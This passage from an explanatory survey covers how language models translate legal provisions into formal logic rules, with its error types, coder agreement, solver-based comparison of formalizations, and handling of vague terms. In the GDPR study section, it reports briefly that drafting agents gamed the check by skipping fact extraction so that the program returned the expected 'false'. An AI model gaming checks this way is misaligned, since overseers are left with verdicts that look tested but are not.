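faulty:   ¬(latePayment → mayDisconnect)
correct:  no rule from latePayment to mayDisconnect
```

Suppose a customer pays late, and the company sends a notice and disconnects the line under another clause that permits this. The policy allows the disconnection because it only denies that lateness is enough, but the faulty formula forbids it. The formula also implies that every customer has paid late. The form is similar in Zin and colleagues' traffic rule, under which crossing the white line does not also violate a separate ban on overtaking.

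### Four hard kinds of provision in the GDPR

For their April 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues built a system that runs several checks on its output before a person sees it. A drafting agent writes a scenario of 200 to 300 words from a GDPR article, ending in a yes/no question. It also writes rules with conditions and exceptions, and lists facts from the scenario. An ordinary program then applies the rules to the facts and returns true or false.

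Four other agents then score each draft from 0 to 100, judging whether the scenario is realistic and relevant, whether the rules are well formed, whether the answer follows from the rules and facts, and whether the whole sample is legally correct. The drafting agent uses their comments to try again until the average score exceeds 70. Four hundred samples passed. Six annotators picked 120 that seemed clear, sorted them into good and bad cases, and gave them to a legal expert for a second review.

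The averaging is lenient, since a sample could pass with a score of 0 from the legal agent if its other three scores were 100, for an average of 75. The annotators each reviewed different samples, so there is no measure of their agreement. The study reports no error rate, but it describes failures case by case and names four kinds of provision that the system handled badly.

**Absolute rights.** Some rights leave no room for weighing interests, but the system tended to weigh them anyway. Nguyen and colleagues don't work through a case, but Article 21 offers a clear one. A person can object to direct marketing, and the company must then stop, whatever its reasons for continuing. For some other kinds of processing, the same article lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. A model could easily carry that exception over:

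```
correct:  objectsToMarketing(X) ⇒ [F] sendMarketing(X)
faulty:   the same rule, plus a stronger one:
          compellingGrounds(X)  ⇒ [P] sendMarketing(X)
```

A company that keeps sending advertisements because its business depends on them breaks the law but satisfies the faulty rules.

**Narrow exceptions.** In one scenario, the manufacturer SteelForm hires an outside provider to run medical checks on machine operators. SteelForm's HR department then asks for the underlying data, including anxiety scores and medication use. Article 9(2)(h) lets health professionals process such data for occupational medicine, but it doesn't cover staffing decisions by an employer. The system treated the whole programme as one activity and concluded that HR could store and use the data. In simplified form:

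```
faulty:   healthData(D), occupationalMedicine(D) ⇒ [P] process(D)
correct:  healthData(D), healthProfessional(C), occupationalMedicine(C, D)
            ⇒ [P] process(C, D)
```

C is the organization that processes the data. The faulty rule omits C, so a permission meant for the medical provider applies to everyone.

**Violations by omission.** A company can break the law by doing nothing, but a list of facts usually records what happened. Nguyen and colleagues found that the system failed to record legally important absences. Again they give no worked case for this type. Under Article 33, a company must report most breaches of personal data to the authority, within 72 hours where feasible. In Prolog notation, leaving aside the exception for low-risk breaches, the rule might be:

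```
faulty:   violation(X) :- dataBreach(X), failedToReport(X).
correct:  violation(X) :- dataBreach(X), deadlinePassed(X), not reported(X).
```

Suppose the recorded facts include a data breach and a missed deadline but no report. The correct rule yields a violation from these facts, but the faulty one does so only if someone also enters the failure to report as a separate fact.

**Procedural safeguards mistaken for conditions of a right.** Article 20 gives people a right to receive their data in a reusable format and take them to a competitor. In another scenario, Nina asks the fitness service StrideSync for her data. The system made a completed identity check part of the test for whether the data were hers:

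```
faulty:   personalDataOf(X), identityVerified(X) ⇒ dataConcernRequester(X)
correct:  personalDataOf(X)                      ⇒ dataConcernRequester(X)
```

Nina has the right even while StrideSync is verifying her identity, and the check only affects when StrideSync may safely hand over the data. Under the faulty rule, she does not have the right until the check is complete. The system avoided this mistake in a similar scenario, where a fitness app offered its subscriber Sofia only screenshots and PDF summaries. There, its rules correctly implied that she had the right regardless of what the company did.

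Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these failures come mainly from abstraction choices rather than logical errors. An abstraction choice is a decision about what the atoms stand for and which details to leave out. In the SteelForm case, every inference from the rules was valid, but the translation had left out the difference between the doctor and the employer, so a better solver would still reach the wrong verdict.

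The examples support this explanation, but "mainly" may be too strong. Two of the four checking agents looked for badly formed rules and invalid answers, and the system revised low-scoring samples before people saw them. Errors of abstraction were therefore bound to make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

Some logical problems remained. One set of rules required eight separate negative facts, such as `no_vital_interests_basis`, to establish that no exception in Article 9 applied. The verdict was right only because the list of facts contained all eight. Normally the side that relies on an exception has to establish it, but these rules reversed that burden, much as the long version of the closing ban did.

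Some errors came from the extracted facts. In a scenario about consent, a company planned to tick the advertising box in advance and make consent harder to withdraw. The question was whether the new design was lawful, but the extracted facts described the old, lawful one. In another scenario, a customer of an online pharmacy left the box for marketing emails empty, but the extracted facts still listed the emails as necessary for legitimate interests and for performing the contract. Both are legal conclusions that depend partly on vague terms.

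Agents also sometimes manipulated the formalization to produce the expected answer. If that answer was "false", the agent could skip extracting facts. No condition would then hold, so the program would return "false" without testing the rule.

### What a parser or a solver can find

Most of these errors produce well-formed rules. The table separates errors that a program can find by inspecting the text of the rules from errors that a solver can find by reasoning with them. Neither method requires a test case with a known answer.

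| Error | Inspecting the text | Reasoning with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | Yes | The solver can't load the rules |
| Conclusion repeated in the precondition | Yes, with an added check | No |
| Missing default | A hint: a permission with no ban to override | No |
| Permission written as an obligation | No | Only if it conflicts with another duty |
| "Or" written as "and" | No | Only if the conditions can't all hold together |
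| Surplus or missing precondition | No | Rarely |
| Invented atom | Only if it isn't on an agreed list | No |
| Inconsistent name or unconnected reference | Yes, given a list of the facts that users can enter | No |
| Exception too wide, or safeguard treated as a condition | No | No |
| Missing or outdated facts | No | No |

A parser might accept even the rule with `closeComplaint(X)` on both sides, because the definition of a DDL rule in Horner and colleagues' paper doesn't forbid it. Searching for unconnected atoms is useful and takes little computation, but it requires a list of the facts that come from the complaint file. Without that list, a program can't distinguish `consentConsumer(X)`, which is one of those facts, from `clause8.2.1.c.complied(X)`, which another rule should supply.

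A solver helps most with finding conflicts. If the translation contains both the closing ban and the faulty duty to close, a complaint with consent triggers two opposite duties, and a solver can find that case by itself. It can't determine which rule is wrong, and it will find no conflict if the translator has given the duty priority over the ban. The result also depends on the logic. Governatori and Mullins note in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* that one issue for a defeasible deontic logic is whether it derives permissions from conflicting norms. A logic that does could derive a permission to close the complaint from this conflict.

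Among the errors that no program flags, people are more likely to notice a rule that is too strict than one that is too lenient. A strict rule, as with the unconnected reference to clause (c), raises a false alarm about a supplier that followed the procedure, and the supplier has good reason to object. When a rule is too lenient, as with the missing ban or SteelForm's HR department, the company passes the check, and the people affected may never learn that it took place. Comparing the rule with a second formalization, as in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, can reveal some of these cases, but only if the second version doesn't contain the same mistake.

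## How can one test that the formal rule means what the text means?

Most errors that parsers and solvers miss can be found only by comparing the rule with something else. Experts encode the same text as different rules, so an expert's formalization, the obvious choice for comparison, does not work well as a gold standard.

### Three coders and one Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in DDL. The three already worked together on a coding project. In the first week, each worked alone on the exceptions for fair dealing, such as copying for research or for reporting the news. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of atoms, then each worked alone on three other sections, which define copyright and its infringement.

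A program counted how many atoms and rules each pair of coders had in common, going by the text alone. The researchers then tidied the files by hand and counted again. They standardized names and tenses, removed words such as "the", and fixed rules that would not run. These are the averages for the three pairs, with the range for tidied rules in brackets:

| | Atoms, as written | Atoms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
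|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no shared list | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% (11–29%) |
| Week 2, shared list of atoms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% (27–53%) |

Horner and colleagues report 3% agreement by meaning for independently written rules, but the figure in Witt and colleagues' own tables is 17% after tidying. The only 3% in those tables is for one pair of coders in the second week, before tidying. Neither number really measures meaning, because the tidying mostly addressed syntax. The weeks also covered different sections, so the shared list may not explain the whole rise in agreement.

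Some of the mismatches were harmless. For example, one coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two. Other mismatches can change the result. The Act gives copyright owners a rental right over literary works "other than a computer program". One coder put "not a computer program" in the precondition, while another wrote a general rule and a stronger exception for computer programs. The two versions give the same result when the facts state whether the work is a program. When they don't, only the second coder's general rule applies, just as only the short version of the closing ban applied when a file didn't mention consent.

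A few mismatches between the coders' versions plainly change what the law means. Section 40(2) lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard in deciding whether copying is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, and the third wrote them as ordinary facts.

Training helps encoders agree, up to a point. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint without peer review, two groups of four students in Dhaka encoded mostly the same sections after lessons in DDL and in a fixed way of naming atoms. When the research team monitored the work, 97% of the two groups' rules matched in meaning, but only 37.5% matched when the groups then encoded other sections independently. The monitoring may partly explain the higher figure, and two groups that received the same lessons can make the same mistake.

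### Why an expert's version is only one reading

If experts differ this much, a model's score depends on whose version it has to match. The usual one-to-one matching of rules makes this worse. For one snippet of the telecommunications code, Horner and colleagues' gold standard has three rules, while the models typically wrote six that were more detailed. Even if all six were correct, at most three could be matched, so the model's precision could not exceed 50%.

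Discussion among the experts can remove slips and differences of style, but it often can't establish which reading is correct. Witt and colleagues explain that in Australia only the courts can conclusively interpret a statute, and they hear a matter only if somebody's immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. A coder therefore can't ask a court in advance whether the "or" in some clause is inclusive or exclusive. Horner and colleagues add that even after a dispute, the authoritative reading covers only the provisions the court used. A later case with slightly different facts may lead to a new interpretation.

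Court rulings can still rule out some encodings. One of the three coders used a single atom for "research or study", but an Australian court has considered the two words separately, so the single atom may depart from the law. Most provisions of most codes have no such ruling. Checking each rule directly against the text, as Horner and colleagues do with their six-question score, requires no gold standard but still relies on one reader's interpretation.

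### Similar structure, different outcomes

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compares generated decision models with an unusually good reference, the published models behind a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit for a project such as a wind turbine. Experts wrote these networks of questions and decision tables by hand from the Environment and Planning Act. Graus had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of 95 of them from the legal text.

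A program then compared the shapes of each pair of networks, using the lengths of the shortest paths between their nodes. When GPT-5.1 saw only the legal text, the average similarity was 0.32 for models that decide which rules apply to a project and 0.36 for models that check whether a notification or application meets the requirements. Telling it which inputs and outputs the official model used raised these to 0.43 and 0.55. (A score of 1 means the same shape.)

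However, comparing how two formalizations look is a poor way to tell whether they mean the same thing. Mensfelt and colleagues note that one text can have several formalizations that differ in names, structure or level of detail. For example, about half of the nodes in the official Dutch models only pass a value along unchanged, and GPT-5.1 left most of these out.

Graus therefore also ran both versions on the same inputs:

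```
outcome similarity = inputs on which both versions give the same result
                     ──────────────────────────────────────────────────
                                     all inputs tested
```

For 58 of the models, there were few enough possible inputs to test them all, 13,080 in total. Averaged over these models, the generated versions gave the official result on 51% to 53% of inputs. Structural similarity and agreement on results often differed. The version that checks notifications about wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 but gave the official result on only 30% of inputs, while the version for alarm systems had a structural similarity of 0.37 and gave the official result on all of them.

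Graus calls the alarm version a valid simplification because it ignores two yes/no questions whose answers never change the official result. But the official model also checks that the applicant has answered them. The test used "yes" and "no" but apparently never a blank. If an answer were blank, the official model would presumably find the requirements unmet, while the generated version could accept the form. Unless the website already forces people to answer, the 100% result depends on having left blanks out of the test.

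The percentage of inputs handled correctly can also hide a serious error. Another official model decides whether a planned turbine triggers a duty to notify the authorities. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more, and is not in the North Sea. These four yes/no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and only one leads to the duty. A faulty version that never imposed the duty would score 15 out of 16, or 94%, failing only in the ordinary case of a single turbine on land. Counting rare combinations as much as common ones can therefore make the test lenient, although Graus, who notes this equal weighting, treats it as making the test strict.

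Each of the 58 official models had five generated versions, each made with a different worked example in the prompt. Under the best prompt, the best of the five versions matched the official model on every input in 19 cases and on at least 90% of inputs in 29. Someone without the official model would not know which of the five to choose.

### Reading the rules back in English

Without a reference model, a lawyer has to judge the translation directly. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on formulas for the GDPR, point out that legal experts need to validate such formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. An obvious remedy is to translate the formulas back into English.

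Suppose a model does this for a formal version of the complaint clause that omits the ban. An accurate back-translation would read, "A supplier may close a complaint if the consumer consents. A supplier may also close it after complying with clause (c), (d) or (e)." Many lawyers would approve this, because they know the clause and supply the missing "only" themselves. The back-translation would be more useful if it also listed what the rules leave open, with statements such as "Nothing here forbids closing a complaint in other cases."

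Translating rules back into English can also hide a broken connection between them. A model would probably turn both `cannotResolveIn15Days(X)` and `-resolvable15Days(X)` into "the supplier can't resolve the complaint within 15 days", so the reader wouldn't see that the solver treats them as two unrelated conditions.

The roundtrip check in *Faithful Autoformalization* replaces the reader with a second translation into logic, but it finds only unstable translations. Suppose the first step turns "may close" into a duty. The next step renders that duty in English as "must close", and the second translation into logic produces the same duty, so the two logical versions match despite the error. A person or program still has to compare the English with the original text.

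### Test cases and majority votes

Coders can use test cases to check a translation against outside evidence, which Witt and colleagues call acceptance testing. They write small cases with expected answers, based on the statute's definitions, explanatory material and court decisions, and check whether the rules return those answers. Witt and colleagues recommend starting these tests during coding, although in their own experiment they did only a preliminary round with selected case law.

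People test only the cases they think of, so they may never try the open complaint that exposes the faulty duty to close. Testing every case soon becomes impractical, since ten yes/no atoms allow 1,024 cases and thirty allow more than a billion.

Another approach is to translate the text several times and see whether the results agree. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* describes how Li and colleagues did this for mathematics in 2024. They generated several formalizations of a statement, checked which were equivalent, and used the agreement to select one. The most common version is often a sensible choice for a mathematical statement, but it is a riskier choice for an ambiguous statute, because agreement among most models doesn't establish which reading a court would adopt. The disagreements may be more useful than the most common version, because each one identifies a case that somebody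 needs to decide.

### Searching for a case that separates two formalizations

Two formalizations are logically equivalent if they give the same result in every possible case. Chip designers routinely use solvers to check circuits for this kind of equivalence. If f_A and f_B are the results of formalizations A and B, the formula f_A ⊕ f_B, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", describes the cases on which they disagree. If the solver finds that no case makes this formula true, A and B are equivalent. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample.

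Julius Vernie and Matthias Grabmair, who wrote *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, illustrate this with an invented rule on personal data. The data have to be deleted if "(a)" the retention period has expired, "(b)" the person has requested erasure, and nothing in the text says whether (a) and (b) are alternatives. With *p* for the expired period and *e* for the request, the two readings of the duty to delete are:

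```
f_A = p ∨ e     either is enough
f_B = p ∧ e     both are necessary
```

| p: period expired | e: erasure requested | f_A: delete? | f_B: delete? | f_A ⊕ f_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

So A and B disagree exactly when one condition holds and the other doesn't. In the second row, for example, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ended last month and the patient has not asked for erasure. Assuming the hospital had a legal basis for holding the records, it may not keep them under A but may under B. A lawyer can decide, without seeing a formula, whether the hospital may keep them.

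Real formalizations are harder to compare because they rarely have the same atoms. Vernie and Grabmair's method, published in May 2026, has six steps.

1. **Rule trees.** Several models each turn the provision into a tree. The root is the legal consequence, such as "the practice is prohibited". Each branching point combines the conditions below it with "and" or "or", or with the negation of either, and the leaves are yes/no questions.
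2. **Matching.** Another model groups the points that stand for the same legal concept in different trees, with at most one point per tree in a group.
3. **A shared interface.** For each pair of trees, a program finds the deepest concepts that both contain. These become the variables, and the program ignores everything below them. If one tree divides "erasure requested" into requests through different channels and the other doesn't, the comparison treats the request as a single fact.
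4. **Solver search.** The solver Z3 looks for an assignment of yes and no to the variables that makes f_A ⊕ f_B true.
5. **Minimal edge cases.** The program drops one fact at a time from that assignment and asks whether the trees could now agree. If they couldn't, the fact was unnecessary and stays out. What remains is an edge case, a smallest set of facts that forces the disagreement. The program then excludes the cases this covers and searches again until it finds no more.
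6. **Stories.** The program groups edge cases that come from the same fork in the trees and picks the one with the fewest facts. A model rewrites it as a short story with a question for a lawyer.

The matching step is the weakest, because a wrong match can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. Vernie and Grabmair could not measure its accuracy, since no benchmark exists and experts might well match the concepts differently. They measured consistency instead, by running three candidate models five times on three provisions. Only Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent results on all three, so they used it throughout. They inspected its matches and found them mostly accurate, though it sometimes failed to match concepts that belonged together.

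### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair applied the method to ten provisions from the GDPR, the AI Act, consumer law and other areas of EU law. Nine models each wrote one tree per provision, which gives 36 pairs of trees per provision and 360 in total.

For each pair, they calculated *coverage*, the share of the two trees that lies at or above the shared interface. Agreement is meaningless when coverage is low. Below 0.2, 97% of pairs came out equivalent because so little was left to compare. They therefore kept only the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4. About half of these were equivalent. The other half differed, with between one and 58,283 edge cases per pair.

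Coverage hardly predicted the number of edge cases (rank correlation 0.09). Vernie and Grabmair conclude that two formalizations can share most of their concepts and still decide many cases differently. For example, the two readings of the retention rule contain the same concepts and differ in one "or". The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because trees that match at a deeper level usually have more variables to compare. More variables allow more edge cases, which could offset any real tendency for similar trees to agree. The number of edge cases also doesn't measure how much a disagreement matters, because one misplaced "and" near the root can produce thousands.

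Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees disagreed with 71% of the trees they were compared with, and Qwen 3.5's with 32%. A higher rate does not necessarily mean a worse model, since a model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right. The rates also varied widely by provision, from 0% on one to 100% on another for several models.

### A police system and a gym contract

The selection steps left 148 edge cases to turn into stories. One concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer characteristics such as race. The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, the company SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers race from face shape. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.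 Is the system prohibited?

- **Prohibited:** Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3
- **Not prohibited:** Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5

Four models treated the words about law enforcement as a separate exception that covers any such use by the police. Another four also required lawfully acquired data. The tree by the ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did not contain this fork. Vernie and Grabmair found the same dispute among people but take no side in it. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading.

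The two camps may not both have encoded a defensible reading. Claude's tree lifts the ban only if both halves of the exception apply, while Gemini's lifts it if either does. Taken literally, Claude's version would also deny the exception to someone who labels lawfully acquired images outside law enforcement, which the text seems to allow. So even a lawyer who prefers Claude's answer on SecureBio should not adopt its rule unchanged.

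The other published story revealed a clear error. Under Article 3 of the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not individually negotiated if it was drafted in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A supplier who claims that a standard term was negotiated must prove it.

Maria joins a gym. During the meeting, the manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria has no chance to change it, and the gym can't show that anyone negotiated it. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 make the clause unfair, and Kimi K2.5's does not:

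```
Kimi:  notNegotiated = draftedInAdvance ∧ supplierCannotProve
GLM:   notNegotiated = draftedInAdvance ∨ supplierCannotProve
```

Kimi's version requires both conditions, so a supplier could escape the directive by improvising its terms. Vernie and Grabmair call this an encoding error, because the burden of proof is a procedural safeguard, not a further condition. Nguyen and colleagues found the same confusion in their GDPR rules, which made an identity check part of the right to receive one's data.

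GLM's answer is correct even though its rule is wrong. Both trees make drafting in advance part of the definition of "not negotiated", but the directive gives it only as one situation that always counts, and there can be others.

### Errors that every model makes

Suppose, in a variation on Maria's case, that the manager improvises the clause and the gym admits that Maria had no say in it. Nobody drafted the term in advance, and the gym has not failed to prove a negotiation, because it never claimed one. If a user answers "no" to both questions, Kimi's formula and GLM's formula both wrongly treat the term as negotiated. Because the formulas agree, f_A ⊕ f_B is false, so the solver never returns this case and no lawyer sees the story.

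The same happens with any number of models. If all nine misread a provision in the same way, every pair of translations is equivalent on that point, just as if all nine were correct. Shared errors are quite likely because the models learned from much of the same public text. In this study they also received only the provision, without the definitions, recitals or court decisions that a lawyer would consult. If a definition elsewhere in the regulation changes the meaning of a word, all nine could easily miss it. The comparison also can't find errors below the shared interface.

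Adding a human formalization helps only where its author reads the text differently from the models. A decided case can expose an error that everyone shares, because its outcome doesn't depend on any of the formalizations. The two methods work well together because the solver finds cases that nobody thought to test, and a lawyer's decisions on them become test cases for the next version of the rules. Vernie and Grabmair similarly plan to use the stories as feedback to models that revise their own trees.

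The stories also need checking, because a model writes them and Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether each one matches the facts the solver found. The full SecureBio story, for instance, gives the system a medical purpose, which this exception doesn't mention and which might distract a reader. If a story gets a fact wrong, the lawyer decides a different case from the one on which the formalizations disagree.

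## What happens to vague words such as “reasonable”?

Most disagreements between formalizations so far came from "and", "or" and exceptions. Many norms also contain words whose application is uncertain even when the grammar is clear, such as "reasonable" in a duty to respond "within a reasonable time". A solver can't use a phrase like that until a person or a program specifies what would make it true.

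### A settled core and a disputed margin

The best-known account of the problem is by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he considers a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but he asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argues that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" but will also have "a penumbra of debatable cases". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of language *open texture*.

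"Reasonable time" has only a small core of clear cases. A reply the next morning is in time and one after two years is late, but for almost any delay in between, the answer depends on the complaint. Hart contrasted determinate rules with variable standards like this, which require a fresh judgment in each case.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. As Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, so the atom `vehicle(truck)` is true and a solver would apply the ban. Many people would object that the rule is meant to keep out traffic and doesn't apply to memorials.

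Open texture differs from grammatical ambiguity, where a sentence has a few distinct readings. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example "the red light is on until the blue light comes on", which leaves open whether the red light then goes off. Choosing a reading removes the uncertainty. The dispute over police systems and Article 5 of the AI Act involved this kind of ambiguity. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a word can have both problems. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and someone who settles on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress is enough.

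A gap is different because no rule covers the case. For example, a code might regulate complaints by phone and letter but not mention chat. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025), judges facing a gap reason from related provisions or general principles, or sometimes dismiss the claim.

Some formal languages can report gaps and conflicts. A program in Catala, the programming language for statutes, returns one error when no rule yields a value and another when two exceptions both do (Heydari and Leowald, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). A vague word triggers neither error once the translator has given it a meaning, because the program then has an answer for every case.

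### Four ways to translate "within a reasonable time"

Take an invented norm: "A supplier must respond to a complaint within a reasonable time." A translator can leave the phrase as an undefined atom for a person to decide, replace it with a number, define it by factors, or drop it. In Prolog, for complaints that the supplier has answered after D days, the results might be:

```
atom:     breach(X) :- complaint(X), not reasonableTime(X).

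number:   breach(X) :- complaint(X), days(X, D), D > 14.

factors:  breach(X) :- complaint(X), urgent(X), days(X, D), D > 2.
          breach(X) :- complaint(X), not urgent(X),
                       not needsOutsideRecords(X), days(X, D), D > 14.
          breach(X) :- complaint(X), not urgent(X),
                       needsOutsideRecords(X), days(X, D), D > 30.

dropped:  breach(X) :- complaint(X), not responded(X).
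```

Suppose a customer disputes a roaming charge in complaint 419. The matter isn't urgent, but the supplier needs records from a foreign network and replies on day 25.

| Translation | Verdict on complaint 419 |
|---|---|
| Undefined atom | Whatever the reviewer enters |
| Limit of 14 days | Breach |
| Limit of 30 days | No breach |
| Factors | No breach, because the supplier needed outside records |
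| Phrase dropped | No breach, and a reply on day 400 would pass too |

If a vague word is left as an undefined atom, the program reports a breach when nobody enters anything about complaint 419, because negation as failure treats whatever can't be proved as false. Leaving the word undefined is therefore less neutral than it seems.

Listing factors looks most like what a careful manager would do. But the list contains three numbers that aren't in the norm, and it may omit something that matters, such as whether the supplier told the customer about the delay.

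The line with `D > 14` doesn't show that anyone made a choice, because a norm that said "within 14 days" would produce the same line. The solver's proof for complaint 419 would also look the same: the supplier took 25 days, 25 is more than 14, so there is a breach. Every step is valid, but a reader can't tell whether a legislator or a language model set the limit.

The tests from the previous section help only in part. Comparing translations from different models reveals the choice of deadline if one used 14 days and another 30, but not if they all used 14. A back-translation would read "within 14 days", which looks fine to anyone who doesn't check it against the original wording.

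A number can also change how people behave. If a fault prevents a customer from calling the emergency services, a reply on day 13 is hardly reasonable, but the supplier still passes a check that only tests whether it met the numerical deadline.

### Do models notice that a term is open?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use *ambiguity collapse* to describe cases where a model produces only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district trying to comply with a state law in 2023 asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts" instead of having people review each book. Their paper describes the risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

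Van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging, in the NLL2FR proceedings of December 2025, report a small test with a formal model of an invented criminal provision. It punishes anyone who drives under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat. The sentence has two readings:

```
alcohol ∨ (substances ∧ threat)
(alcohol ∨ substances) ∧ threat
```

A drunk driver who endangers nobody is guilty if the threat requirement applies only to the other substances, and innocent if it also applies to alcohol. In all 10 runs, ChatGPT wrote the version that requires a threat for both, and further prompting did not get it to write the other. This test shows that a model can give the same answer every time to a question the text leaves open, but it is only indirect evidence about vague words because it concerns the scope of "and".

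That is a problem for any method that looks for disagreement between runs. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies such a method to 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. A model formalized each requirement five times and a solver compared the versions. This process flagged 12 requirements as ambiguous. In one pair, the thresholds for detecting air covered flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 belonged to both. The driving provision would have passed this screening, because ChatGPT read it the same way all ten times.

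Models disagree with one another when they apply vague terms to cases. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had four models act as customer service agents in 400 simulated returns under Amazon's returns policy, which requires, for instance, that some items be "unused". The seven possible outcomes included a full refund, a refusal and escalation to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Agreement between two runs of the same model ranged from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1.

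Four-way agreement is harder to reach than agreement between two runs, so the 4.2% isn't directly comparable with the two-run rate. People who annotated ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. The policy contained badly scoped conjunctions as well as vague words. Still, a customer's refund depended heavily on which model answered, and sometimes on which run.

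None of these experiments measured how often a model replaces a vague word with a meaning of its own when it formalizes a norm, or how often it warns the user that it has done so. The size of the problem in translation is therefore unknown.

### Marking the term or asking the author

The simplest remedy is to keep the vague term as an atom and label it as open. Van Leeuwen and colleagues did something close to this with Article 698 of the Japanese Civil Code. Under the article, someone who steps into another person's affairs to save that person from imminent danger is not liable for resulting damage, unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. The model has one atom for bad faith and another for gross negligence, and a user can set each to true, false or unknown. Van Leeuwen and colleagues count this article among their successes, although the model defines neither term.

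They also warn against dividing such atoms further without support in the text, because each new condition may build in a choice by the modeller. A useful label would record the original phrase and who is to decide it:

```
complaint(X) ⇒ [O] respondInTime(X)

OPEN  respondInTime
      source:   "within a reasonable time"
      decides:  complaints manager, with written reasons
      default:  unknown
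```

The "unknown" value prevents the software from reporting a breach just because nobody has filled in the field. The weak point is recognizing which words are vague. A program can search a text for "reasonable", "appropriate" and "undue", but such a list would miss "vehicle". Almost any general word has borderline cases, and a translator that marked every such word would leave the solver with nothing to decide.

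Asking the author for clarification works best when the author is available and has an answer. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, none of the 64 requirements remained ambiguous after clarification guided by the solver's results. That is a good result for consistency, but the count would also have dropped to zero if the clarification had put a flow of 200 in the wrong range, so the person who answers has to know which range is safe.

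A company can ask its own policy department what it meant by "reasonable", but people encoding statutes can rarely ask whoever drafted them. The author may also have had no particular limit in mind, or may have chosen a vague word because negotiators couldn't agree on a precise one.

### Keeping several readings in parallel

A translator can also keep several candidate formulas and work out what they jointly determine. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) order candidates by logical strength. One formula is stronger than another if the first entails the second, as "within 14 days" entails "within 30 days". They then run two searches, one for the weakest candidates that guarantee the original statement and one for the strongest candidates that the statement guarantees.

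Suppose the candidates for the complaint rule are limits of 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. Suppose also that, for ordinary billing complaints, everyone accepts that a reply within 14 days is reasonable and a reply after 60 days isn't, while 30 days is in dispute. With D again for the number of days:

```
sufficient:  D ≤ 14              anyone who meets this has complied
necessary:   D ≤ 60              anyone who fails this is in breach
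residue:     D > 14  and  D ≤ 60 nobody has settled these cases
```

Complaint 419 falls in the residue, so the program should send it to a person instead of returning a verdict. The residue also shows what to ask the author, which is whether a reply between day 15 and day 60 is in time.

The two limits have different uses. An auditor who enforces the 14-day limit will never pass an unreasonable reply but will fail some reasonable ones. A customer planning around the rule can rely on an answer within 60 days if the supplier complies. Acar and Goldweber call a formula safe if it errs only in the direction its use allows.

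Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security rules for Amazon's cloud services, where a term such as "authenticated" may mean any valid credential or a particular combination of certificates and signed tokens. Experts judged the chosen formula safe in all 20 cases. The most common formalization was unsafe in 25% of them, which adds to the doubts about majority votes. But 20 cases is a small sample. Even if one in ten of the method's selections were unsafe, all 20 would be safe about 12% of the time. Among another 152 statements, a model flagged suspicious selections, and human reviewers confirmed three as unsafe. They treat three as a minimum because nobody inspected the selections that weren't flagged.

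The safety proof assumes that every entailment the system accepts between a candidate and the English text holds. A language model judges these entailments, one small comparison at a time. For "reasonable time", it would have to judge that 14 days is always soon enough, which is false for the customer who can't call the emergency services. The edges of the disputed zone therefore need their own conditions, which may also be vague.

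### Deciding when the case arises

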